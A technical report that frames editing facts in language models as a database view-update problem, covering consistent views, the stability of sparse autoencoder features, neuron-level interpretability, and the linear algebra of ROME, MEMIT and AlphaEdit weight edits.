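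No complement can stay constant. One store might have pieces 1 and 3, and another pieces 2 and 3. The vendor sees two pieces either way, so a complement must have different values for the two stores. After one sale, both stores have only piece 3. A constant complement would then have two different values for the same base state, which is impossible.

Gottlob and colleagues therefore let the complement lose information, as long as it never gains any. The list of pieces is a complement of the vendor's view, and each sale removes a line from it. This alone doesn't determine which line is removed. They order the complement's states and require each edit to leave the complement at or below its starting state. For the result to be unique, the order must never put two base states with the same view below a common state.

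Ordinary inclusion fails this test. The lists {1, 3} and {2, 3} are both part of {1, 2, 3}, so a store with three pieces could sell either piece 2 or piece 1. Suppose instead that one list is below another only if it results from removing pieces at the low end. Then {2, 3} is below {1, 2, 3} but {1, 3} isn't, so the store sells the oldest piece first. Defining the order by removal from the high end gives another policy in the paper, selling the newest piece first. The two policies have the same complement and differ only in the order.

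Gottlob and colleagues call a view consistent if the overall effect of an update on the view determines what happens to the base, whatever steps the user took. They prove that a view is consistent exactly when it has a complement and an order of this kind. A constant complement is the special case in which no state is below any other in the order.

A small addition can make a view inconsistent. Suppose the store sells its newest piece first and numbers each new piece one higher than the highest in stock. It has pieces 66 and 87, and the vendor sells one piece and buys one. If the sale comes first, piece 87 is sold and the new piece is numbered 67, so the store has 66 and 67. If the purchase comes first, the new piece is numbered 88 and then sold, so the store still has 66 and 87. The vendor sees two pieces in both cases.

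### Writing the policy as a program

Recent systems mostly leave the choice to a programmer. *Programmable View Update Strategies on Relations* (Tran, Kato and Hu, 2019) describes its system, BIRDS, as a formal version of the dialogue between Keller's software and the database administrator. The programmer writes the policy in Datalog, a query language based on logical rules.

Their example is again a view that pools the rows of two tables, so that a new row could go into either table or both. The sample program settles this with three rules:

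1. Delete from the first table any row that is missing from the updated view.
2. Delete from the second table any row that is missing from the updated view.
3. Insert into the first table any row that is in the updated view but in neither table.

Suppose the first table contains 1 and the second contains 2 and 4. The user changes the view from 1, 2, 4 to 1, 3, 4. The program adds 3 to the first table and deletes 2 from the second.

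BIRDS then checks that the program satisfies the GetPut and PutGet laws. For a restricted part of Datalog, the check accepts exactly the programs that satisfy the laws. But passing doesn't show that the programmer chose the right table, since a program that sent 3 to the second table would also pass.

*Incremental Relational Lenses* (2018) also moves view updates out of the database system and into the programming language. A lens is a pair of programs, one that computes a view and one that applies changes in the view to the underlying data. The paper implements an earlier proposal for lenses on database tables and makes it orders of magnitude faster by translating only the changes to the view instead of the whole view.

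Programming the policy also reverses the usual order, in which one starts with a view and looks for a policy. Tran and colleagues point out that for any program that writes changes back, at most one view satisfies both laws. If the program is written in the restricted part of Datalog, their software can work out the view's definition from it. Nobody can work out the program from the definition of the pooled view, because that definition treats the two tables alike and the program has to give one priority.

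## Whether features and graphs are views in the database sense

The database theory assumes that a view is a function. The same tables always give the same list of employees and bosses, and the software recomputes the list by the same rule after any change to the tables. Without this assumption, the equation *f*(*T*(*s*)) = *u*(*f*(*s*)) has no definite meaning, because *f* might differ between the two sides.

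For a model, *s* is the weights. People read at least four things out of a model that they might then ask to change: single neurons, the features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, the attribution graph for one prompt, and a graph of triples collected by asking the model questions. Most of these depend on something besides the weights, such as a prompt or a second network. They can still be views, since a database view also needs a query, and permanently fixing the extra inputs makes the result a function of the weights. The harder questions are how arbitrary those inputs are and whether the result still describes the model after an edit.

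| Candidate | Fixed in addition to the weights | Left out | After an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Nothing for the neurons' weights; texts and a describer for their labels | Attention, and how neurons combine | Weights can be read again exactly; labels may be out of date |
| Features | A trained dictionary and a set of texts | Whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild | A frozen dictionary still gives numbers, perhaps poor ones |
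| Attribution graph | A transcoder, one prompt and a pruning rule | Other prompts, the reasons for the attention pattern, weak effects | Has to be redrawn, with a transcoder made for the old weights |
| Queried triples | The questions and a rule for reading the answers | Confidence, other wordings, anything nobody asked | The same questions can be asked again |

### Neurons and queried triples

A neuron's weights are part of the base state. One set determines which inputs activate the neuron, and another determines what it adds to the model's activations. Listing these numbers for some chosen neurons is like dropping columns from a table, so the list is an exact view. But most people would phrase a request in terms of "the Colorado neuron", and that label also depends on which texts a researcher looked at and on who or what wrote the description.

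The list also distinguishes between models that behave identically. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that shuffling the neurons of a feed-forward layer, together with their weights, leaves the layer's function unchanged. Two models could therefore give the same answer to every question even though neuron 12 in one computes what neuron 4,000 computes in the other.

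A ROME edit is visible in this view, but not in a helpful form. ROME moves the output vectors of the layer's neurons along one common direction, by different amounts. Comparing the neurons before and after the edit would show small changes in many of them, but probably no neuron whose label had changed from "Paris" to "Lyon".

Queried triples are the closest match to a database view. Once someone fixes the questions and a rule for turning answers into triples, such as always taking the most probable next words, the weights determine the graph. No training is needed, and asking the same questions again after an edit updates the graph. The rule can't involve random sampling, because the same weights could then give different graphs. If a second model converts the answers into triples, its weights are part of the view's definition and must also stay fixed.

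This graph lacks integrity constraints. The company's tables can't give one department two managers, but a model may answer that the capital of France is Lyon and also that Paris is the capital of France, and both triples then belong in the graph. Without such constraints, it is hard to know in advance whether a request has any translation, because nobody has a list of the graphs that some setting of the weights could produce.

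### A dictionary has to be trained first

The comparison with databases is weakest for the dictionary, the full set of features in an autoencoder or transcoder. An administrator defines a database view in advance by writing a query, and the view is exact. A dictionary is learned from the model's activations. It is approximate, and it depends on the training text, the number of features, how many can be active at once, and the random seed that sets the starting weights.

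Two methods turn a dictionary into a function of the model's weights, and each has a drawback. The first is to freeze the dictionary. A frozen autoencoder still returns a number for every feature after an edit, but training fitted those features to the old model, so they may describe the new activations badly. The second is to retrain the dictionary after every edit with the same data and seed. But if a small change in the weights leads training to a different solution, a user who asked for a change to feature 12 gets a new dictionary with no matching feature to compare.

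If a transcoder is frozen, its features can't show an edit to the layer it was trained to imitate. Suppose ROME changes a feed-forward layer so that the key for France returns the value for Lyon. Nothing before that layer has changed, so on the prompt "The capital of France is" the layer's transcoder receives the same input, activates the same features and predicts the old output. The edit appears only as a larger gap between the predicted and actual outputs, and perhaps in the features of later layers, whose inputs do change. An autoencoder on the layer's output would at least receive the new activation.

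Attribution graphs miss the same things because they use transcoders, and they also depend on a prompt and a pruning rule. In SCAN, for example, Liu and colleagues approximate one node's effect on another by multiplying a gradient by an activation. They then add up the direct and indirect effects and keep the highest-ranked nodes until their combined effect reaches a chosen share of the total. A different share gives a different graph of the same computation.

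### How much the features depend on the training run

Paulo and Belrose measured the effect of the seed alone. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

Features have no natural order, so the researchers had to pair them up to compare them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back. The researchers paired the features twice, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner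 both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight autoencoders.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1). Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Someone editing how the model handles those citations would have found a feature for them in one run but perhaps not in the other.

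These percentages vary with the setup. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older type of autoencoder, and cite earlier work in which more than 90% of features were shared.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, and compared each with one trained on 500 million. In one common design, the share of features that matched the large run under the same strict test rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction quality was already close to the large run's. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same features.

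The disagreement may be less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2, differing only in their seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. (The model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ from those behind the 42% figure.) Most features reappeared either in almost every run or in hardly any. The researchers then compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features because those are active less often, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

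The unstable features also lie in a part of the activation space that reappears from run to run, though the individual features don't. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs often divide the same region in different ways, an ambiguity of basis.

Such an ambiguity can change what an edit means. For example, one surveyor might record positions along axes pointing north and east, and another along axes pointing north-east and south-east. Either set of coordinates can be converted into the other, so in database terms the two views hold the same information and have the same complements. But "increase the first coordinate and leave the second alone" means moving north for the first surveyor and north-east for the second. Similarly, two dictionaries could be equally good for reading a model and still give different meanings to "turn this feature up and leave the others alone".

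### Missing features and compound features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller features). The seed experiments are evidence against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity, mainly using eight autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

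To test completeness, they copied single features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and the copied feature duplicated it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smallest autoencoder's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the second-smallest's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

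To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein split into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components explained only about 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, so the breakdown is far from exact.

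Leask and colleagues explain compound features with an example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. Training favours the nine combined features because it rewards using few active features. A request to change how the model treats blue concerns one feature in the small dictionary and three in the large one. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which is reasonable for reading a model but gives an editor another arbitrary choice to make.

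### Reconstruction error as information outside the view

Write *x* for an activation, *x̂* for the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and *e* for the error, so that *x* = *x̂* + *e*. The features determine *x̂*, and adding *e* gives back *x* exactly. For a single activation, then, the error is a complement of the features. (It isn't a complement for the weights, since one activation on one text is far too little to reconstruct a model.)

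A simple way to intervene on features is to change some of them, decode the result and add the old error *e* back. In Bancilhon and Spyratos's terms, this holds the complement constant. SCAN in effect does the same by adding only the difference between the transcoder's edited and unedited outputs. Any part of the old fact that lies in *e* therefore remains after the edit.

That part could be substantial. In the GPT-2 experiments by Leask and colleagues, making the dictionary 128 times as large, from 768 to 98,304 features, cut the mean squared error by a little over half, from 2.72 to 1.14. Their copying experiment also shows that some of a small autoencoder's error consists of features it lacks, so treating the error as noise would be a mistake.

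Holding the error constant doesn't guarantee consistency either. Suppose two features have directions 60 degrees apart, and the encoder measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. Setting the first feature to 1 also gives the second a reading of 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. A threshold in the encoder may suppress such a reading, but the directions can't all be perpendicular if the dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions. So someone can set the features and read back different values, which violates the PutGet law. The request "first feature on, second feature off" may have no translation even into a change in activations.

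### The case for one right dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a correct list of features may exist. Suppose every activation is exactly a sum of a few feature directions, at most *K*, and the inputs are varied enough to use every combination. They prove that, under some technical conditions, no other exact dictionary can represent the activations with fewer active features. A dictionary with a shorter list of features would need at least twice as many active features for some input. As with Hegner's theorem about complements, uniqueness comes from restricting what counts as admissible.

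The theory predicts that a dictionary too small to hold the whole list learns the most common features first, and that larger dictionaries keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors rather than generate more text. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger size up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

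This is decent evidence that dictionaries have a stable core, at least in embedding models. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to correct an obscure fact, because the theory predicts that a dictionary will find the rarest features last.

### The return to single neurons

The other way to avoid the arbitrariness of trained dictionaries is to do without them. Researchers had turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

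*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread such examples, including some that Cammarata had helped to find. The essay treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "neuron poles". It estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. It attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons expanding to detect related things, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one calls a single thing, and calls the audits behind it preliminary.

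A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. A second model, given a short written description of a neuron, could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.

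The critics dispute how much this reduces the problem. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons that 23 open models needed for each token. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person could perhaps understand any one of those neurons, but would still have many to go through before changing a fact.

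Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore spread across neurons but still readable. This weakens the argument that nobody can find a fact among the neurons, but it doesn't support the idea of one neuron per fact.

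Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Neuron labels made before fine-tuning are therefore more likely to fit afterwards. This result may not carry over to locate-then-edit methods, because they write one fact in directly, while fine-tuning adjusts a model through many small training steps.

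If the favourable findings hold up, neurons are the better view for an editor. They need no second training run, so they don't depend on a second random seed. A feed-forward layer's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, plus a constant in some models, so there is no reconstruction error and only the neurons' labels would still be approximate.

### Which view to use and which weights to change

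The argument about neurons and dictionaries is about which view of a model to use. That is a separate question from which weights to change, though the two are easy to confuse. In the small company, one person could work from the list of employees and bosses and another from the list of departments and managers, which are two views of the same tables. Even if everyone agreed to use the list of employees and bosses, they would still have to decide whether Ann moves to Design or Bo takes over Sales.

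A neuron in Shone and Dunlap's first study shows the same thing in a language model. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Suppose everyone agrees that neurons are the right view and that this one means "John", and a user wants the model to name Luke as the author of the fourth Gospel. An editor could make the neuron add "Luke", stop it from responding to the Gospel question and let other neurons supply "Luke", or change an earlier layer so that the question activates different neurons. Any of these might produce the requested answer, perhaps alongside other changes, but the first would probably damage the model's answers about the password cracker.

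The readable neuron does help a user word the request. Someone who can see that the neuron is used for both facts can ask for Luke in the Gospel and for no change to the program's name. This is like adding the department column to the employee view. In the extreme case, a request could specify every weight of every neuron, which would leave only one possible weight change, but the user would then be dictating that change instead of asking for a different fact.

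The choice of weights can also remain open when nobody disputes the view. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) describes two quite different weight edits to an image classifier, each of which stopped the model from recognising one class and had little effect on the others.

The two ambiguities affect each other when someone adds "and leave everything else alone" to a request. With a dictionary, that usually means leaving the other features alone, and which features those are depends on the training run. Two editors using dictionaries trained from different seeds can therefore word a request identically but ask for different activations. If they agree on a dictionary, they will be asking for the same activations, but they still need a rule for choosing weights that produce them.

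## Why one requested output leaves the weight change open

If an edit changes only one linear layer, all the weight changes that produce the desired activations can be described exactly. ROME edits one such layer, the second matrix of a feed-forward block, and its successors edit several of these matrices one at a time. The condition below is ordinary linear algebra, but this report's interpretation of it in terms of translations and complements is original, as is its interpretation of the editing methods as update policies.

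### The condition for one layer

Call the matrix *W*. Given a key *k*, it returns the value *Wk*. The request is for the key *k*∗ (for France, say) to return a new value *v*∗. Write *r* = *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ for the difference between the requested value and the current one, and assume it isn't zero. The editor also has a protected set, here a list of keys *K*₀ whose outputs must stay exactly as they are. A change Δ, added to *W*, then has to satisfy two equations:

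- Δ*k*∗ = *r*, so the key for France returns the new value.
- Δ*k* = 0 for every key *k* in *K*₀, so the protected outputs stay the same.

A linear layer's output for a sum of keys is the sum of its outputs for each. Fixing the outputs at the protected keys therefore also fixes them at every vector one can make by scaling those keys and adding them up. These vectors are the span of the protected keys, and there are three cases:

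1. If *k*∗ lies in the span of *K*₀, there is no solution. The protected outputs already determine the output at *k*∗, so Δ*k*∗ has to be zero and can't equal *r*.
2. If *k*∗ lies outside that span, and *K*₀ together with *k*∗ spans the whole input space, there is exactly one solution. The two equations then determine what Δ does to every possible input.
3. If *k*∗ lies outside the span of *K*₀ but the keys together don't span the input space, there are infinitely many solutions. Some direction is at right angles to *k*∗ and to every protected key, and adding any multiple of it to any row of Δ breaks neither equation.

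The feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL have 6,400 inputs and 1,600 outputs, so *W* has 10.24 million weights. One request imposes 1,600 equations, which leaves more than 10.2 million numbers free. Each protected key that isn't in the span of the others adds 1,600 more equations. With 6,399 such keys, at most one weight change satisfies the request, and with 6,400 no edit is possible.

### A layer with three weights

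Suppose a layer has three inputs and one output, which measures how strongly the layer promotes the word "Lyon". Its weights are *w* = (2, 1, 0). The key for France is (1, 1, 0), so the output for France is 2 + 1 = 3, and the request is to raise it to 5. Germany has the key (1, 0, 0) and the output 2. Spain, with the key (0, 1, 0), and Belgium, with the key (0, 1, 1), both have the output 1.

| Protected | Changes that carry out the request |
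|---|---|
| Germany | (0, 2, *t*), for any number *t* |
| Germany and Belgium | (0, 2, −2) only |
| Germany and Spain | None |

Keeping the output for Germany unchanged means the first weight can't change. The second weight then has to rise by 2, and the third can change by any amount *t*. With *t* = 0 the weight change is as small as possible, but the output for Belgium rises from 1 to 3. With *t* = −2 the weights become (2, 3, −2) and the output for Belgium stays at 1. An editor who checks only France and Germany can't tell these two results apart.

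If the editor protects Germany and Spain, the edit is impossible because the key for France is the sum of their keys. As long as their outputs stay at 2 and 1, France's output has to stay at 3.

### When the protected outputs form a complement

In database terms, *W* is the base state, the output at *k*∗ is the view, and the outputs at the protected keys *K*₀ are a second view. Two matrices give the same two views exactly when their difference sends *k*∗ and every key in *K*₀ to zero. If these keys span the input space, only the zero matrix does this, so the two views together determine *W* and the protected outputs form a complement. Otherwise, more than one matrix gives the same two views, and the protected outputs do not form a complement.

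In the example, Germany and Belgium together form a complement, but Germany alone does not. Germany and Spain don't form one either, because they leave the third weight free, yet protecting both makes the requested edit impossible. A protected set can therefore rule out an edit without determining all the weights.

Whether the layer can satisfy a request depends only on the keys. If *k*∗ lies outside the span of *K*₀, the editor can give it any value, whatever the current weights are, so the request meets Bancilhon and Spyratos's requirement that it work in every base state. In the small company, by contrast, whether Cal could work for Max while Dee stayed with Bo depended on departments that the user couldn't see.

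### How large the change has to be

When there are many solutions, an editor can ask for the smallest. Split *k*∗ into a part inside the span of the protected keys and a remainder *k*⊥ at right angles to it. Any permitted Δ sends the first part to zero, so it has to produce all of *r* from the remainder: Δ*k*⊥ = *r*. A matrix can't stretch a vector by more than its own norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which gives a lower limit:

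- ‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖*r*‖ / ‖*k*⊥‖

The change Δ = *r k*⊥ᵀ / ‖*k*⊥‖² satisfies both equations and has exactly this norm, so it is the smallest change. When only Germany is protected, *k*⊥ is (0, 1, 0), which has length 1, and the smallest change has norm 2. Protecting Belgium as well shortens *k*⊥ to (0, ½, −½), which has length 0.71, and raises the norm to 2.83.

In the database examples, a request either worked or failed, but an edit to a layer can be possible in principle and still require a very large weight change. If *k*∗ makes an angle of one degree with the span of the protected keys, the smallest change that achieves the edit is about 57 times as large as it would be at a right angle.

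Making the least change also selects a complement, even if the editor didn't choose one deliberately. The least change preserves the output at every input orthogonal to *k*⊥. With only Germany protected, those inputs include (0, 0, 1), so the third weight stays at 0 and Belgium's output changes. An editor who wants to preserve Belgium's output, and doesn't mind changing the output at (0, 0, 1), would want the larger change.

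### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as update policies

All three methods use a formula to compute the weight change from keys and target values. In the table, *K* holds the keys of existing knowledge as columns, *K*₁ the keys in the current batch of edits, *R* the corresponding differences *r*, and *K*ₚ the keys of earlier edits.

| Method | What it minimises | The change Δ |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | ‖Δ*K*‖², with Δ*k*∗ = *r* exactly | *r*(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗), where *C* = *KK*ᵀ |
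| MEMIT | ‖Δ*K*₁ − *R*‖² plus a weighted ‖Δ*K*‖² | *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where *C*₀ is a weighted average of *kk*ᵀ |
| AlphaEdit | ‖Δ*PK*₁ − *R*‖² + ‖Δ*P*‖² + ‖Δ*PK*ₚ‖² | *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹ |

**ROME** carries out the request exactly and disturbs the old outputs as little as possible in total. Meng and colleagues assume in their derivation that *C* is invertible, which means that the old keys span the whole input space. An editor who insisted on protecting all of those keys exactly could therefore never edit anything. ROME avoids this by letting every old output move a little. (The derivation also assumes that *W* already fits the old keys and values as well as any matrix could. Minimising the movement ‖Δ*K*‖ gives the same formula without that assumption.)

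Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how far the output at another key *k* moves. It moves by *p* times *r*, where

- *p* = (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

*p* measures the overlap between the two keys after rescaling the space so that the old keys spread equally in all directions. ROME leaves the output unchanged exactly where *p* is zero. Those inputs fill all but one dimension of the space and don't include *k*∗, so their outputs are a complement. ROME is in this sense a constant-complement policy, but the complement differs for each subject.

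Hu and colleagues computed *p* for pairs among 128 keys and found overlap in every layer of every model they examined. Most values were close to zero, a few were large, and larger models had less overlap. Their conclusion that lossless editing is impossible when keys overlap is true of ROME's formula, but not of every weight change. The keys for France and Germany overlap in the example above, and every change (0, 2, *t*) edits one without affecting the other. An edit can leave every protected output unchanged unless *k*∗ lies in the span of the protected keys, and 128 keys in a space of several thousand dimensions may well leave room for such an edit.

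MEMIT allows some error on both new and old keys. To insert thousands of facts at once, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, minimize the sum of the squared errors on both sets of keys, with a weight on the old ones that is typically 15,000. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective.

For a single edit in a single layer, MEMIT's weight change is ROME's multiplied by *q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* = *k*∗ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*∗. The layer's output for *k*∗ therefore always falls short of *v*∗. This violates the PutGet law, which requires that reading the output back return exactly what the editor wrote. The user may not notice, because the request was only for "Lyon" to score higher than "Paris", and a smaller change can be enough for that.

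**AlphaEdit** (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives priority to the old keys. It multiplies the change Δ by a matrix *P* that removes every direction in the span of those keys, so that Δ*P* sends them to zero. For a single edit with no earlier ones, the formula becomes *r*(*Pk*∗)ᵀ / (1 + ‖*Pk*∗‖²). Since *Pk*∗ is the remainder *k*⊥, this is the least change from above with a 1 added to the denominator. The 1 comes from the penalty on the size of the change and keeps the change small when *k*⊥ is short, but the edit is then weak.

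The three-weight layer illustrates the differences. Suppose a sample of old keys contains Germany's key 99 times and (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) once each. Suppose also that MEMIT gives old and new errors equal weight, and that AlphaEdit treats only the direction of Germany's key as occupied.

| Policy | France (wanted: 5) | Germany (was 2) | Belgium (was 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 5.00 | 2.02 | 2.98 |
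| MEMIT | 4.01 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| AlphaEdit | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| AlphaEdit with almost no size penalty | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Protect Germany and Belgium exactly | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The shortfalls for France are larger than would be acceptable in a real model because the keys here are so short. None of the first four policies protects Belgium, because its key isn't in the sample.

### What AlphaEdit protects in practice

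Fang and colleagues prove that projecting the change leaves the output at every old key unchanged. The proof requires some directions outside the span of the old keys. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that the sampled keys typically span the whole input space, in which case an exact *P* would be zero and no edit would be possible. AlphaEdit finds these directions by approximation, ranking directions by how strongly the sampled keys use them and treating any below a small cut-off as unused.

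Old outputs therefore do change. *BetaEdit* measured this change across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and found that it kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT. The paper proposes keeping the projection and restoring the penalty on disturbing old keys, which AlphaEdit had dropped.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that the projection removed almost nothing in a version of Llama 3 8B. Only a few dozen of the layer's 14,336 input directions exceeded the cut-off, so *P* was nearly the identity matrix. Switching the projection off made little difference to the scores for edit success, paraphrases or neighbours. The weight of the size penalty mattered a great deal, and all three scores collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Lowering the cut-off to protect more directions improved the neighbour scores, but edits and paraphrases failed much more often, as expected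 if the stronger projection leaves a shorter *k*⊥.

Under the linear condition, almost every request still has infinitely many solutions when a few dozen directions are protected, so the size penalty determines which one is used. With its default settings, AlphaEdit behaves more like a policy of small changes than the constant-complement policy its name and theorem suggest.

*FisherEdit* measures the size of a weight change differently, giving a larger penalty to changes in weights that the model's predictions are more sensitive to. It estimates this sensitivity from 1,000 examples in a general knowledge test. On Llama 3 the method raised the neighbourhood score modestly, from 73.3% to 75.7%, and left edit success at almost 100%. Even a policy of making the smallest change therefore requires someone to decide which weights count for more.

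Even an exact projection would protect only the keys in the sample. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the original results well. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 99% of the edits succeeded, but the share of neighbouring facts that passed fell from 89% to 69%. The study also notes that the guarantee depends on finding the right token for the subject. If the method reads the key at the wrong token, it protects the wrong directions.

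### Choosing the key and the value more carefully

The formulas take *k*∗ and *v*∗ as given, but these are choices too. ROME averages its key over 50 random opening texts and finds its value by search. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) keeps AlphaEdit's formula but changes its inputs.

They collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and found the directions that these keys have most in common, such as whatever marks a word as a proper noun. Write *U* for the matrix of those shared directions. SUIT replaces the key by

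- *k*′ = *k* − *UU*ᵀ*k*

which is the key with its shared part removed. This has the same form as *k*⊥. If AlphaEdit's own projection does almost nothing, then using *k*′ amounts to adding the shared directions to the protected set.

For the value, SUIT searches for two directions, *w*₁ for the new answer and *w*₂ for the old one, and roughly swaps how much of each the activation *h* contains:

- *δ*′ = (*h*·*w*₂ − *h*·*w*₁)*w*₁ + (*h*·*w*₁ − *h*·*w*₂)*w*₂

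After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, SUIT preserved 74.2% of neighbouring facts and AlphaEdit 31.0%. (The reproducibility study scored neighbours differently, so its 69% isn't comparable with AlphaEdit's 31.0% here.) SUIT also did slightly better on the edits themselves and on paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, 81% of the effect of AlphaEdit's change came through the shared directions, compared with 2% for SUIT. Since both methods use the same formula, the choice of what to protect and what to write probably matters more than the formula. Either of SUIT's two modifications alone improved on AlphaEdit's overall score, and the two together did best, so the gain doesn't come from the key alone.

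SUIT has the same limit as other forms of protection. Removing more of the shared part kept improving the neighbourhood score, but beyond some point edits and paraphrases began to fail.

One of Park and colleagues' checks gives direct evidence that the requested answer does not determine the value. They split the usual value change, found by an unrestricted search, into a part along *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a part perpendicular to both. Adding only the first part gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67, and adding only the second gave it 0.59, so either part alone could make the model favour the requested answer.

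### One fact has many keys

A user who asks for a new fact about Slovenia presumably wants it to apply to the Republic of Slovenia too. The layer represents the two names with different keys, and an equation for one key doesn't constrain the layer's output for the other unless the second key is a multiple of the first. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the overlap between keys in Llama 2 using the quantity in Hu and colleagues' formula, normalised so that a key has an overlap of 1 with itself. Rephrasing the subject usually reduced the overlap with the original key to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. When a long unrelated text was placed before the subject, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The keys for some unrelated subjects, including Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, overlapped more than they should.

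The request does not specify the output for "Republic of Slovenia", so the policy determines it as a side effect of the overlap. An editor can add an equation for each rewording, but each equation leaves less freedom in choosing the weight change. Yan and colleagues instead attach a small trained module that supplies a common key for the different wordings.

An edit made in English may not carry over fully to other languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English and calculated how much of the change reached the key for the same fact in another language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share for German peaked at about 0.4, near layer 12, while for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. With AlphaEdit, 97% of the edits succeeded in English, 90% in German and 59% in Hindi.

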